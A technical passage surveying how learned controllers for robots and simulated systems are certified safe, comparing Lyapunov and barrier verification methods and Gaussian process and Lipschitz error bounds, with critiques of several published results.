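The excluded ball is necessary because the constant margin β makes the condition impossible to satisfy at the target. For the pendulum, the ball's radius is 0.4 in the theory but 0.63 in the solver's formula, which compares 0.4 with the squared distance. To prove convergence to the target itself, Zhou and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the exact linearised equations there, and that a quadratic Lyapunov function for the LQR controller covers the ball. A designer should therefore either switch to the LQR controller inside the ball or check that the quadratic function also works with the learned controller.

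SMT solving becomes slow for larger networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* reports tests on a pendulum using networks with 128 neurons per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, dReal took about 989 seconds to check the decrease condition, and two of the four runs did not finish within an hour. With two hidden layers, the check took more than an hour.

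### Counterexample search over a Gaussian process model

The barrier version of this search does not need a neural network. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) writes h as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions and restricts the input to a finite list of values. One solver call looks for weights that satisfy the robust condition at a finite set of states. A second call looks for a state where the resulting function fails, and any such state is added to the set. The search may never end, but if the first call finds that no weights work, then no function of that form satisfies the condition, which failed neural training cannot show.

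The test system is a simulated jet engine with two state variables. The model comes from 35 noisy measurements, the error in each component is at most 0.05, and the input takes one of nine values between −2 and 2. The search returns a quadratic h.

The published condition requires ḣ ≥ 0 at every state in the region and for every error in the box, with no γh term. The published h can't satisfy this everywhere because its highest point is inside the region. The engine's input affects only x₂, so it can't change ḣ along the curve where ∂h/∂x₂ = 0. On that curve, ∂h/∂x₁ changes sign at the highest point, so the model's velocity in x₁ would have to be at least 0.05 on one side of the point and at most −0.05 on the other, which is impossible for a continuous model. Adding γh to the condition removes the problem, because h is large near its highest point.

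The printed coefficients also give h the wrong sign at one corner of the starting set and one corner of the unsafe set. Reversing the sign of the x₁ coefficient corrects both, so the printed sign is probably a misprint.

### Sums of squares

If the model and the certificate are polynomials, algebra can replace the search over states. Take a mass on a spring with friction, with position x₁ and velocity x₂, whose model is ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. For V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²,

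−V̇ = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂/2)² + (3/4)x₂²

If the rate at which V decreases under the model can be written as a sum of squares, then V never rises under the model, because a sum of squares cannot be negative. A semidefinite program can search for such a decomposition. The condition is linear in the model error, so if the error lies in a box, the program only needs to enforce the condition at the corners.

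For a condition of degree six, the matrix in the sum-of-squares program has 10 rows with two state variables, 84 with six and 455 with twelve. Robey and colleagues note that sum-of-squares methods apply only to polynomial systems and scale poorly. Searching for a controller at the same time makes the problem harder because it introduces products of unknown coefficients. The approach suits a polynomial model fitted to data. A neural network or a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel needs a polynomial approximation, and r must include the approximation error.

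### Sampled constraints with a Lipschitz correction

Robey and colleagues learn h from recorded expert runs and require the robust barrier condition to hold at each recorded state with a margin, using the expert's own input. If the margin is 0.1 and the left-hand side of the condition changes by at most 5 per unit of state, the same input satisfies the condition at every state within 0.02 of the recorded one, so the proof needs no search over inputs. They also require h to be negative at artificial points in a ring around the data, to keep the safe set close to the data.

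The theorem requires limits on the Lipschitz constants, but these are checked only after training. During training, a multiplier on each remaining constraint grows while the network violates that constraint, so persistent violations count for more.

They test the method on a simulated two-legged walker with four state variables. The model uses a hip mass of 10, while the expert data cover masses from 9.25 to 10.75. They set the error bound to 0.1 and note that it could be determined more accurately from the range of masses. In a separate test with additive noise, the robust h let the walker take more steps on average than an h trained without the error bound. Even the non-robust h did much better than the expert controller, which they attribute to the margins at the samples. These results count steps walked, so they are evidence of better control but not of a certified safe set.

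Basu and colleagues add their sampled test, described earlier, to the training loss. If every condition holds at the end of training, the certificate is proved without a separate verifier. Their conditions involve pairs of states and pairs of inputs, so 1,000 sampled states and 10 sampled inputs give 100 million combinations.

### Branch and bound on network derivatives

Branch and bound starts with one large box of states and computes a lower bound on the quantity that must be non-negative, Φ = −F. If the bound is negative, it splits the box in two and tries again, so it only uses small boxes where the condition is close to failing. For a box with centre m and half-widths v_i, a Lipschitz constant K gives

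Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − K‖v‖

With the gradient at the centre and a limit H on the second derivatives, a better bound is

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(m) − Σ |∂Φ/∂x_i(m)| v_i − ½H‖v‖²

On an interval of half-width 0.1 with Φ(m) = 0.05, slope 0.1 and K = H = 1, the first bound is −0.05, so the algorithm has to split the interval. The second bound is 0.035, so it verifies the interval without a split.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* limits the Lipschitz constant of each network layer, which makes H easy to compute. In one such design, a 1-Lipschitz network with one hidden layer of tanh units has H ≤ 0.77. A version that uses third derivatives tightens the bound further. On a bounded region, limiting the Lipschitz constant of V need not rule out any certificate, because a valid V stays valid when multiplied by a positive constant.

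The second bound reduces the number of boxes by a larger factor as the dimension grows. For a smooth Φ on a four-dimensional unit cube, with K = H = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the paper estimates that the worst case requires on the order of 10¹³ boxes with the first bound and 10⁷ with the second. The decrease condition is not smooth, because the motors saturate and the margin contains a norm, so the paper derives a special bound for it.

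The table shows the time to check the decrease condition when V has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Branch-and-bound ran on a GPU, and dReal ran on a CPU. The last two columns give the certified region as a share of the box of states under study.

| System | State variables | Branch and bound | dReal | Certified share | LQR share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | about 989 s, two of four runs unfinished | 71.9% | 23.3% |
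| Unicycle | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s | 62.1% | 50.6% |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | about 107 s, three of four runs unfinished | 39.8% | 0.12% |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 hours | 5.4% | 0.19% |
| Planar drone | 6 | 8.4 minutes | over 6 hours | – | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours | over 12 hours | – | – |

The certified share falls partly because of geometry. An ellipsoid that touches every side of its box fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 52% in three and 31% in four. The pendulum's certified share is close to the figure for its dimension, but the share for the cart with a pole is far below it.

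The larger systems also have very small error bounds. The pendulum's bound grows with its speed and reaches 0.4 radians per second squared. The drone's only error is a horizontal acceleration of at most 0.003 metres per second squared, whereas a 0.1% error in a hovering drone's mass changes its vertical acceleration by about 0.01. The drone result therefore shows that the verifier can handle six state variables, but not that a certificate exists for errors as large as those of a typical learned model.

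The algorithm reports success if the lowest value of Φ is at least −10⁻⁶, even if it is negative. For the drone and the arm, the required rate of decrease is 10⁻⁶‖x‖, which is less than this tolerance wherever ‖x‖ < 1, so a run that stops because it has reached the tolerance does not prove that V decreases there. Adding 10⁻⁶ to the required decrease would fix this.

The certified region also has to lie inside the box of states that the engineer studied. The paper sets the level of V to its lowest value at sampled points on the edge of the box, but V could be lower between those points, so the region could cross the edge there. The three conditions the paper verifies don't rule this out, since they only require that V is positive, that V decreases, and that the region contains the excluded ball. Subtracting the Lipschitz constant of V times the largest distance from any edge point to its nearest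 sample would give a safe level.

### Choosing the certificate, controller and region together

If ‖ε‖ ≤ r(x), V decreases on every system in the uncertainty set when

r(x) < −⟨∇V(x), f̂(x, π(x))⟩ / ‖∇V(x)‖

The right-hand side is the speed at which the model's trajectories cross the level sets of V inwards. Dividing V by ten doesn't change this speed, because the margin and the decrease both shrink by the same factor. A small gradient therefore makes a certificate more tolerant of model error only if it is small relative to how fast V decreases.

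The gradient penalty of Zhou and colleagues can still help by changing the shape of V. They use the same margin M r at every state, so the steepest point determines the margin for the whole region. If ‖∇V‖ is 4.43 at that point and 1 at another, the margin at the second point is more than four times as large as necessary. Making the gradient more even reduces the excess, and so does using the exact margin ‖∇V(x)‖ r(x) at each state.

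For the spring, the shape of V strongly affects how much model error the certificate tolerates. The simpler choice V = x₁² + x₂² is proportional to the energy and gives V̇ = −2x₂². This is zero when the mass stops at the end of its swing, so this V tolerates no error there. The choice V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² gives V̇ = −V and tolerates errors up to 0.43‖x‖ in every direction. With r = 0.1, its decrease condition fails only within 0.23 of the target. The smallest sublevel set containing this ball extends 0.4 from the target, so every trajectory ends up within that distance.

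The controller also affects the error bound. Suppose the model error changes by at most K_x per unit of state and K_u per unit of input, and is zero at the target. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L_π, then

‖ε(x, π(x))‖ ≤ (K_x + K_u L_π) ‖x‖

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* suggests this bound and allows L_π = 38 for its pendulum controller. Even with K_u = 0.01, the input term would then contribute 0.38‖x‖. A controller with a smaller L_π reduces the error bound but may return the system to the target more slowly.

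The engineer also has to choose how large a region to certify. The loss in the same paper pushes V above a set value on the edge of the box and penalises variation in V along that edge, so that a sublevel set fills more of the box. A larger region usually includes states where the model has less data and r(x) is larger. If the condition fails at a counterexample even with r = 0, the engineer needs a different V or controller. If it fails only because of the margin, more measurements near that state may be enough, and otherwise the region has to shrink.

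Uncertain physical parameters complicate the search, because the worst parameter value can differ from state to state. If the dynamics are linear in the parameters and the parameters range over a polytope, checking the polytope's corners is enough. Otherwise the verifier has to split boxes over states and parameters together, so verifying a drone with six state variables and two uncertain parameters becomes an eight-dimensional problem.

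Adversarial reinforcement learning can search directly for a large robust safe set. One network controls the system while a second chooses errors to push it out of the safe set. The trained adversary may miss the worst error, so a verifier must still check the resulting set.

### The system that the proof covers

All these proofs cover the systems in the stated uncertainty set, and whether the real system is among them depends on the error bound. The margin can leave little room for a mistake. In the pendulum example of Zhou and colleagues, the required margin is 0.0196 and they use 0.02. They estimate the learned model's Lipschitz constant at 634, and the margin would be too small if the constant were above about 651.

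Jagtap and colleagues report that their jet engine stays safe with probability at least 0.9839. They fix the error box at ±0.05 and use a million random trials to estimate a probability of 0.98 that the true dynamics lie inside it at every state. But the largest standard deviation of their model is 0.036, so at that state the box extends only 1.4 standard deviations in each direction. Under the Gaussian process itself, the true dynamics lie inside the box at that state with probability about 84%, and the probability for all states together cannot be higher. The 0.98 estimate must therefore measure something else, perhaps the share of states where the error is small.

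The controller that runs on the robot must also be the one the proof covers. Jagtap and colleagues choose the input at run time by checking the condition for one arbitrary error in the box, but their theorem requires a single input that works for every error. Checking the condition at all the corners of the box would fix this. A digital controller also needs the sampling margin from the previous section.

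The engineer can use a verified h in a run-time filter and let another controller handle the task. The trained π satisfies the robust condition and respects the motor limits at every state in the verified region, so a filter that uses the same condition always has a solution there. The online methods had to explore to get this recursive feasibility.

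## Comparing how conservative the bounds are

Any valid error bound leaves the earlier proofs intact, so valid bounds differ only in how much performance they cost. Engineers can measure this conservatism in at least four ways:

- the size of the certified region
- the distance between the input the filter applies and the input the task controller proposed
- the share of states where no allowed input satisfies the robust condition
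- the ratio of the error bound to the actual error

Computing the last of these measures requires the true dynamics, so researchers mostly report it for simulated systems. It is also the least direct, because a bound that is ten times too large may cause no problems in the middle of a wide safe set. The cart on the belt shows how the measures can conflict.

### Certifying the belt beyond the last measurement

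Suppose the engineer has dense, noise-free readings of the belt speed for |x| ≤ 0.7, and the model matches all of them. She wants to certify the largest possible interval |x| ≤ b. As before, the motor's limit requires r(b) ≤ 0.5 at the right-hand end, while r can be as large as 1.5 at the left-hand end.

For the kernel bound, take k(x, x′) = exp(−2(x − x′)²), so that speeds half a metre apart have a correlation of 0.61, and assume a norm of at most B. At a distance d past the last reading, that reading alone gives

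r = B √(1 − e^(−4d²))

The same assumption implies a Lipschitz constant of 2B, which gives r = 2Bd.

| Error bound | Assumed constant | r at x = 1 | Largest b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | B = 1 | 0.55 | 0.968 |
| Lipschitz | K = 2 | 0.60 | 0.950 |
| Kernel | B = 2 | 1.10 | 0.827 |
| Lipschitz | K = 4 | 1.20 | 0.825 |

Doubling the constant takes 12 to 14 centimetres off each end, while switching from one type of bound to the other changes b by less than 2 centimetres. No method can improve on 0.95 if the engineer knows only that K = 2, because a belt whose excess speed rises by 2 metres per second per metre from x = 0.7 onwards is as fast as the motor at x = 0.95.

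The kernel bound in the table ignores most of the data, however. Dense readings also determine the slope and curvature of the residual at x = 0.7, which are both zero here. With s = 4d², knowing the first m terms of the residual's expansion at that point (value, slope, curvature and so on) gives

r = B √(1 − e^(−s)(1 + s + s²/2 + … + s^(m−1)/(m−1)!))

At the edge of the belt, the kernel bound is 0.55B from the value alone, 0.23B with the slope and 0.08B with the curvature as well. With the slope, even B = 2 certifies the whole belt. As more readings are added, the bound tends to zero everywhere, because this kernel allows only analytic functions, and an analytic function that vanishes on an interval vanishes everywhere. The extra readings do not tighten the Lipschitz bound. The kernel's advantage therefore comes entirely from its smoothness assumption, which a belt with a worn patch would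 violate.

Choosing a symmetric safe set also makes the result more conservative. For K = 4, the belt is safe on the left as far as x = −1, where r is 1.2. A barrier function for the interval from −1 to 0.825 certifies 1.825 metres of belt, compared with 1.65 for the symmetric one.

### The same region with a different filter

Two error bounds can certify the same region but make the filter change the input by different amounts inside it. In an example with K = 2, b = 0.95, h = b² − x² and γ = 1, the cart is at x = 0.6 and the task controller proposes u = 0. The position-dependent error bound is zero there, and the filter changes the input to −0.05. With a constant bound of 0.5, which certifies the same region, the filter changes it to −0.55.

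The share of states with no solution can also understate how many states the filter fails to protect. If the engineer keeps h = 1 − x² with K = 4, the filter has no solution on the 7% of the belt beyond x = 0.862. Between 0.825 and 0.862 it has a solution, but that solution does not protect the cart. At x = 0.85, for example, full reverse satisfies the robust condition, yet the real belt may still carry the cart to the right at 0.1 metres per second, into the region where the filter has no solution.

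With a single conformal number r, the comparison depends on the calibration runs. If they all stay within |x| ≤ 0.7, every score is zero, so r = 0 and the filter lets the cart drive to x = 1. The 90% guarantee doesn't cover this, because it applies to runs like the calibration runs. If all of the calibration runs go to the edge, and the belt's excess speed peaks there at 0.3, then r = 0.3 and the filter has a solution on the whole belt. The error on this belt depends only on position, so the bound still holds when the controller changes. However, someone has to drive the cart to the edge before there is a certificate, and the margin of 0.3 also applies in the middle of the belt, where the model is exact.

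### Three kernel bounds in a control task

Teutsch and colleagues compared kernel bounds on a one-dimensional control problem that they took from Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*. The next state is

x⁺ = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), with f(x) = e^(−x²) sin(10x)

The controller has no access to f. It must keep x⁺ ≥ 0.05x, which is the discrete-time barrier condition for h = x with γ = 0.95. It minimises (x⁺)² + u² subject to |u| ≤ 2.05. The success rate is the share of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2 where some allowed input satisfies the robust condition.

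With the largest input, a solution exists when the error bound is at most 1.05 + 0.45x + μ(x). This limit is nearly 2 at the right end and about 0.13 at the left end. With the true f in place of μ and no error bound, every test state has a solution, so any shortfall from 100% is due to uncertainty about f.

Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate because it is too large at states far from any data, where σ(x) = 1. With δ = 0.001, B = 1 and the usual choice s = R, it is at least 4.7 there, which is too large for a solution to exist at any state. The bound of Teutsch and colleagues is close to 1 at such states, so a solution exists at roughly half of them even before any data are collected.

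With few data points, the bound of Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe did less than 1.1% better than the bound of Teutsch and colleagues. It fell behind as data accumulated because its scaling factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements. After 1,000 measurements, the bound of Teutsch and colleagues had the largest feasible region of the three, and its control cost was close to the cost with a perfect model.

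The absolute success rates are probably too high, because B = 1 is too small for this f. f reaches 0.98 at x = 0.154 and −0.98 at x = −0.154. With a kernel length scale of 0.07, these two values are practically uncorrelated, so the norm of f must be at least √(0.98² + 0.98²) ≈ 1.38. The full calculation gives a norm of about 2.4. With B at that value, no state without nearby data would have a solution under any of the three bounds. The comparison between the bounds is still informative because all three used the same B.

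A second experiment used chi-squared noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its standard deviation was only 0.014, but heavy tails make bounds that hold at every point more conservative.

| What the bound uses | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sub-exponential tails | 71.6% after all the data |
| A limit on the measured values, with outliers discarded | 0% beyond 50 measurements |
| The variance of the noise only | 0% throughout |

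These bounds do better when the engineer knows more about the noise, and the differences are much larger than those between the three bounds in the first experiment.

### Bounds for noise with a hard limit

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, also separate the error due to missing data from the error due to noise. Their worst-case bound allows for every measurement error having its most harmful sign. Their probabilistic bound assumes that the measurement errors are independent with mean zero, so they partly cancel.

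The table lists each bound summed over the outputs and averaged over 10,000 test points, with the true average error in brackets. The probabilistic bounds use δ = 0.05. The "earlier worst-case bound" is the deterministic one that Zhang and colleagues use. The deep kernel first passes the state through a neural network trained on the same kind of data.

| System | Kernel | Reed, probabilistic | Reed, worst case | Earlier worst-case bound | Abbasi-Yadkori |
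|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 states | Standard | 0.57 (0.06) | 0.86 (0.06) | 1.45 (0.04) | 5.72 (0.10) |
| Linear, 2 states | Deep | 0.15 (0.04) | 0.36 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.04) | 2.72 (0.08) |
| Car, 3 states | Standard | 1.13 (0.10) | 1.96 (0.10) | 2.34 (0.09) | 9.61 (0.41) |
| Car, 3 states | Deep | 0.12 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.03) | 0.49 (0.03) | 2.82 (0.29) |
| Car, 5 states | Standard | 5.60 (0.51) | 10.33 (0.51) | 11.7 (0.30) | 14.0 (0.36) |
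| Car, 5 states | Deep | 0.46 (0.06) | 1.48 (0.06) | 1.54 (0.06) | 4.34 (0.25) |

The tightest bounds are still about 4 to 11 times the true error. As on the belt, the assumption about the function matters more than the type of bound. For the five-state car, the probabilistic bound is just over half the worst-case bound, and switching to the deep kernel divides the probabilistic bound by 12. Reed and colleagues argue that the norm of f should be no larger under the deep kernel than under the standard one, but they do not prove it.

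The comparison is unfair to Abbasi-Yadkori's bound in two ways. First, Reed and colleagues computed it with a noise parameter s slightly above 1, although the noise never exceeded 0.1 or 0.2 and his theorem allows a smaller s. The large value also made the predictions worse in most rows. Second, his bound holds at every point simultaneously, whereas Reed and colleagues' bound holds with 95% probability at one point chosen in advance.

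That difference also affects the safety probabilities they report. They use a stochastic barrier function, which is non-negative everywhere, at least 1 on the unsafe states, and at most η on the starting states. If its expected value rises by at most β per step, the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). A tighter error bound allows a smaller β, which raises this guaranteed probability.

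For a pendulum, the new probabilistic bound gave β = 10⁻⁶, the new worst-case bound gave 0.077, and the earlier worst-case bound gave 0.499. The guaranteed probabilities of staying safe for one step are 0.999, 0.923 and about 0.5, respectively. Over ten steps, the guarantee is still above 0.999 with the probabilistic bound but drops to 0.23 with the new worst-case bound, and the earlier bound gives no guarantee. The tighter bounds also made the certificate faster to compute, which took 136 seconds with the probabilistic bound and 2,979 seconds with the earlier one.

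The proof of the 0.999 figure has a gap. Reed and colleagues take the largest pointwise bound in a region and apply its 95% probability to the whole region, but a bound that holds with 95% probability at each point need not hold with that probability at all points at once. A grid argument like that of Teutsch and colleagues would repair this. With 10⁸ grid points, the factor in the noise term would rise from 2.7 to about 6.8, while the exploration term would stay the same. The probabilistic bound might still beat the worst-case one, but checking this would require recomputing the certificates.

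### What shrinks with more data

Some sources of conservatism multiply the error bound, so they matter less as the bound shrinks. Others set a minimum value for the bound that collecting more data cannot reduce.

| Source | Effect | With more data |
|---|---|---|
| One constant K or B for the whole region | r is too large wherever the function is gentler than its worst part | r shrinks near the new data, but the excess factor stays |
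| Length of the error instead of its component along ∇h | Margin too large by a factor that depends on the shape of the set | Factor stays |
| Union bounds over points, outputs and times | Multiplies the noise term | Grows logarithmically, while the noise term usually shrinks |
| Noise treated as worst case | Puts a floor under r | Floor stays |
| One Lipschitz constant for h in discrete time | Multiplies r | Factor stays |
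| Time between control steps | Adds a separate margin | No effect |

The bound of Lahr and colleagues is the tightest possible when the engineer knows only B and a limit on the noise energy, which is the sum of the squared measurement errors. In simulations, they compared it with Abbasi-Yadkori's bound at 99% probability, averaging over 1,000 random functions with noise of at most 0.01 per measurement. Their bound was much tighter with few measurements. With more measurements it stopped improving noticeably, while Abbasi-Yadkori's bound kept shrinking and eventually became smaller.

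Part of the floor comes from the noise description. For 1,000 measurements, a limit of 0.01 on each error becomes a limit of 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.1 on the sum of their squares, which allows a single measurement to be wrong by 0.32 if all the others are exact. Methods that keep the separate limits give tighter bounds, but must solve a constrained optimisation problem that grows with the data. Lahr and colleagues also warn that the shrinking probabilistic interval may mislead if the noise is biased or correlated. A worst-case floor may therefore be worth accepting for a sensor with an unknown offset, since averaging more readings does not remove the offset.

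A bound can even grow as data are added. The simple version of Zhang and colleagues' deterministic bound needs only the number of measurements N and the largest kernel value. For one output, it is a√(B² + N). With the earlier belt kernel (a = 0.1, B = 5), this is 0.5 with no data and 3.2 with 1,000 measurements. Their tighter version uses the largest value of r(x) over the region, which falls only when measurements are added near where r(x) is largest.

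### Trading margin for a smaller safe set

Zhang and colleagues argue that adding the full margin for the GP error often leaves the filter without a solution. They propose a smaller margin and a smaller safe set. If the input appears in ḣ, the filter uses the margin ‖∇h‖²/q, where q > 0 is a tuning parameter, and tries to keep the state where h ≥ qr²/(4γ). The state may leave this smaller set but not the original one. Increasing q shrinks both the margin and the smaller set.

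To compare this with the ordinary robust condition, move the change in h to the right-hand side. The model must then satisfy ⟨∇h, f̂⟩ + γh ≥ m, where

m = ‖∇h‖²/q + qr²/4 = ‖∇h‖r + (‖∇h‖/√q − √q r/2)²

The square is never negative, so with the same r and γ the new condition is at least as strict as the ordinary one at every state. The two agree only where q = 2‖∇h‖/r. For the cart at x = 0.8 with r = 0.2, the ordinary margin is 0.32 and the new margin with q = 10 is 0.356. Zhang and colleagues let q vary with h, but this does not reverse the result inside the safe set. They focus mainly on barrier functions that must be differentiated several times before the input appears. The calculation does not settle that case, because there are then more ways to distribute the reduction of the safe set.

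### Learning compared with adaptive and observer-based methods

Robust adaptive methods, such as the drone filter of Daş and colleagues, can beat a Gaussian process when physics explains most of the model error, because estimating a few constants takes far less data than learning an unknown function. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety-critical control for robotic systems with uncertain model via control barrier function* that these methods can still be conservative if the largest possible parameter error is large.

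In *Safe robust adaptive control under both parametric and nonparametric uncertainty*, Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2024) combined a robust adaptive barrier function for the unknown constants with a Gaussian process for the remaining uncertainty. They report that this was less conservative than a Gaussian process alone on a simulated robot arm pressing against a partly unknown surface.

More detailed numbers exist for disturbance observers, which estimate the current total model error from the gap between the predicted and measured states. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) compares a safety filter that uses such an observer with one that learns the error with a Gaussian process. Both filters protected a reinforcement learning agent while it trained to fly a simulated drone within a circle.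 The table gives the percentage of safety violations.

| Filter | Episodes 1–500 | 501–1,000 | 1,001–1,500 | 1,501–2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 15.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian process | 91.4 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| Gaussian process, agent trained beforehand on the model | 30.8 | 22.8 | 20.0 | 7.8 |

The observer's estimate was within 5% of the true error from the start. The Gaussian process took at least about three times as long to compute. The agent learned to follow its path in under 2,000 episodes with the observer, but in most trials with the Gaussian process it failed to reach the same quality within 6,000 episodes.

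These results are weak evidence about conservatism. Cheng and colleagues say that the baseline they copied computes its error bound incorrectly and can underestimate the error, so many of the violations may come from too small a bound. A correct bound would presumably have led to fewer violations and more cautious flying. The observer's filter also lacked a full guarantee, because nobody had verified that its h was a valid barrier function under the drone's thrust limits.

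*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) adds a learned residual to the dynamics model and uses a disturbance observer to estimate the remaining error.

The observer still needs an error bound of its own. For n state variables and a sampling time T, Cheng and colleagues use

r = 2√n MT + √n (1 − e^(−aT)) θ

where θ limits the size of the model error, M limits how fast the error can change as the state moves, and a is a gain. They found this bound quite conservative and suggest replacing it with a smaller value from simulations, which would give up the proof.

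On the belt with K = 2, a residual of zero in the middle, a = 1 and T = 0.01, the formula gives θ = 2, M = 7 and r = 0.16. This bound holds everywhere after the first sampling interval, including at positions with no earlier data. The Lipschitz bound at x = 0.95 is 0.5, so the cart can work closer to the edge with the observer if the belt there runs as modelled. This advantage depends on good sensors, because errors in the differenced position readings carry over into the estimate.

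The observer does not enlarge the region that the engineer can certify in advance, because it measures the belt only where the cart already is. If the excess speed does rise by 2 metres per second per metre from x = 0.7, a cart that starts at x = 0.97 goes over the edge even with the motor in full reverse, no matter how accurate the observer's estimate is.

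## Checking whether an error bound can be trusted

Measurements can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant K or norm bound B is too small, but not that it is large enough. If two readings of the belt's speed differ by 0.3 metres per second at positions 0.1 metres apart, the slope between them is 3, which rules out K = 2. If no pair of readings gives a slope above 2, K = 2 may be correct, or the speed may change much faster with position somewhere between the readings.

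In the last example, the engineer had dense, noise-free readings for |x| ≤ 0.7, and the model matched all of them. Every residual is zero, so the steepest slope between residuals and the smallest norm of a function that fits them are also zero. If she uses these values for K and B, the error bound is zero everywhere and the whole belt appears certified. If the belt's excess speed rises by 2 metres per second per metre from x = 0.7 onwards, a task controller that pushes to the right takes the cart over the edge at 0.6 metres per second.

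For the RKHS norm, a short calculation shows that finite data allow any value above the smallest one. With noise-free data, the posterior mean μ passes through every reading. Choose a function g in the RKHS that is zero at every reading but not everywhere. Then μ + tg fits the data equally well for every t, and

‖μ + tg‖² = ‖μ‖² + t²‖g‖²

The cross term vanishes because μ is a sum of kernel functions centred at the readings, and the inner product of g with each of them is the value of g at that reading, which is zero. Since t can be arbitrarily large, so can the norm. Lipschitz constants have the same problem. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make the constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else, as on the worn belt. The paper therefore replaces the constant with an average. This suits learning theory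 but not a safety proof, because the cart still has to cross the steep part.

### Two or three standard deviations

Many implementations avoid choosing B by setting the tube at a fixed multiple of σ(x), usually two or three. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues criticise this practice in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), focusing on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying settings on it. SafeOpt tries only settings whose predicted performance stays above a safety threshold, so its safety depends on the tube. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a heuristic instead of a valid tube, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that such heuristics led to significant violations of the bound in numerical experiments, even in relatively benign settings.

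A fixed multiple of two standard deviations is too small for any norm bound B under Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with s = R and δ = 0.01. The factor in front of σ(x) is at least √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 3.03 here, even if B is zero and there are no data. With the two readings on the belt, it is 4.3 before adding B. If the engineer instead assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the tube for the whole belt still needs about 5.7 standard deviations.

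Fiedler and colleagues propose computing the factor from a valid formula, which restores the guarantee if B is correct. They regard the need for B as the central obstacle to using these algorithms in practice, because B is very hard to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. Their alternative, LoSBO, relies only on a known Lipschitz constant for safety, and in their experiments it was safe and outperformed existing methods on several classes of functions. A Lipschitz constant has an everyday meaning that a norm of 5 lacks, since an engineer can at least discuss whether a belt's speed might change by 2 metres per second over one metre.

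*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) also argues that an algorithm with any fixed B has no formal guarantee in practice. It uses conformal prediction instead and allows violations up to a target rate.

### Estimating the RKHS norm

The norm of the interpolant μ is a lower bound on the norm of f. Jang and colleagues describe finding a reliable, non-conservative upper bound as an open problem, and mention multiplying the interpolant's norm by a safety factor as a practical option. If every residual is zero, the interpolant's norm is also zero, so this estimate is zero whatever the factor.

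It can also fail with ordinary data. The interpolant of the two earlier belt readings, 0.05 at x = 0 and 0.10 at x = 0.8, has norm 1.0. A safety factor of two gives B = 2, which limits the excess speed at the right-hand edge to 0.135 metres per second if the readings are exact. But a belt could match both readings and still run 0.2 metres per second too fast at that edge, in which case its norm would be at least 4.7.

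Some methods extrapolate the interpolant's norm as data accumulate. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) reviews earlier attempts, most of which have no guarantees. One of them needs noise-free, evenly spaced samples, and its estimate was an upper bound in experiments but is not proven to be one in general. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm from data with a statistical guarantee and assumes only that f lies in the RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further by proving that the resulting optimisation algorithm is safe. Finite data are consistent with any norm above the minimum, so such a statistical guarantee must also rest on some assumption about how the unseen part of f resembles the seen part.

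Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the extrapolation a theoretical basis. They sample f on finer and finer grids and track the squared norm of the interpolant, which can only rise if each grid contains the previous one. If f is slightly smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, the missing part of the norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of ρ, the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample. Their first algorithm fits the curve

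‖μ_ρ‖² ≈ c − c′ρ^β

and returns √c. If the squared norm is 3.00, 3.50 and 3.75 as ρ is halved twice, for example, the fitted curve levels off at 4, so the estimated norm of f is 2.

The second algorithm aims to give an upper bound. It measures how much the interpolant changes at each refinement, fits a power of ρ to those changes, and sums all the remaining changes as a geometric series. The table shows some of the results with Matérn kernels, which vary in smoothness (0 is the roughest).

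| Function on [−1, 1] | Kernel | First algorithm | Second algorithm | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Matérn 0 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 | 1.59164 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 0 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 1 | 21.190 | 21.288 | 21.192 |
| sin(2πx) | Matérn 2 | 64.734 | 65.031 | 64.689 |

Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but in the second row its estimate falls short by less than 0.002%. The shortfall is harmless in itself, but it confirms that the algorithm extrapolates a fitted trend, which doesn't prove a bound for any finite data set. They compare this to the normal approximation in statistics, where the limit theorem is exact but applying it to finite samples is partly heuristic.

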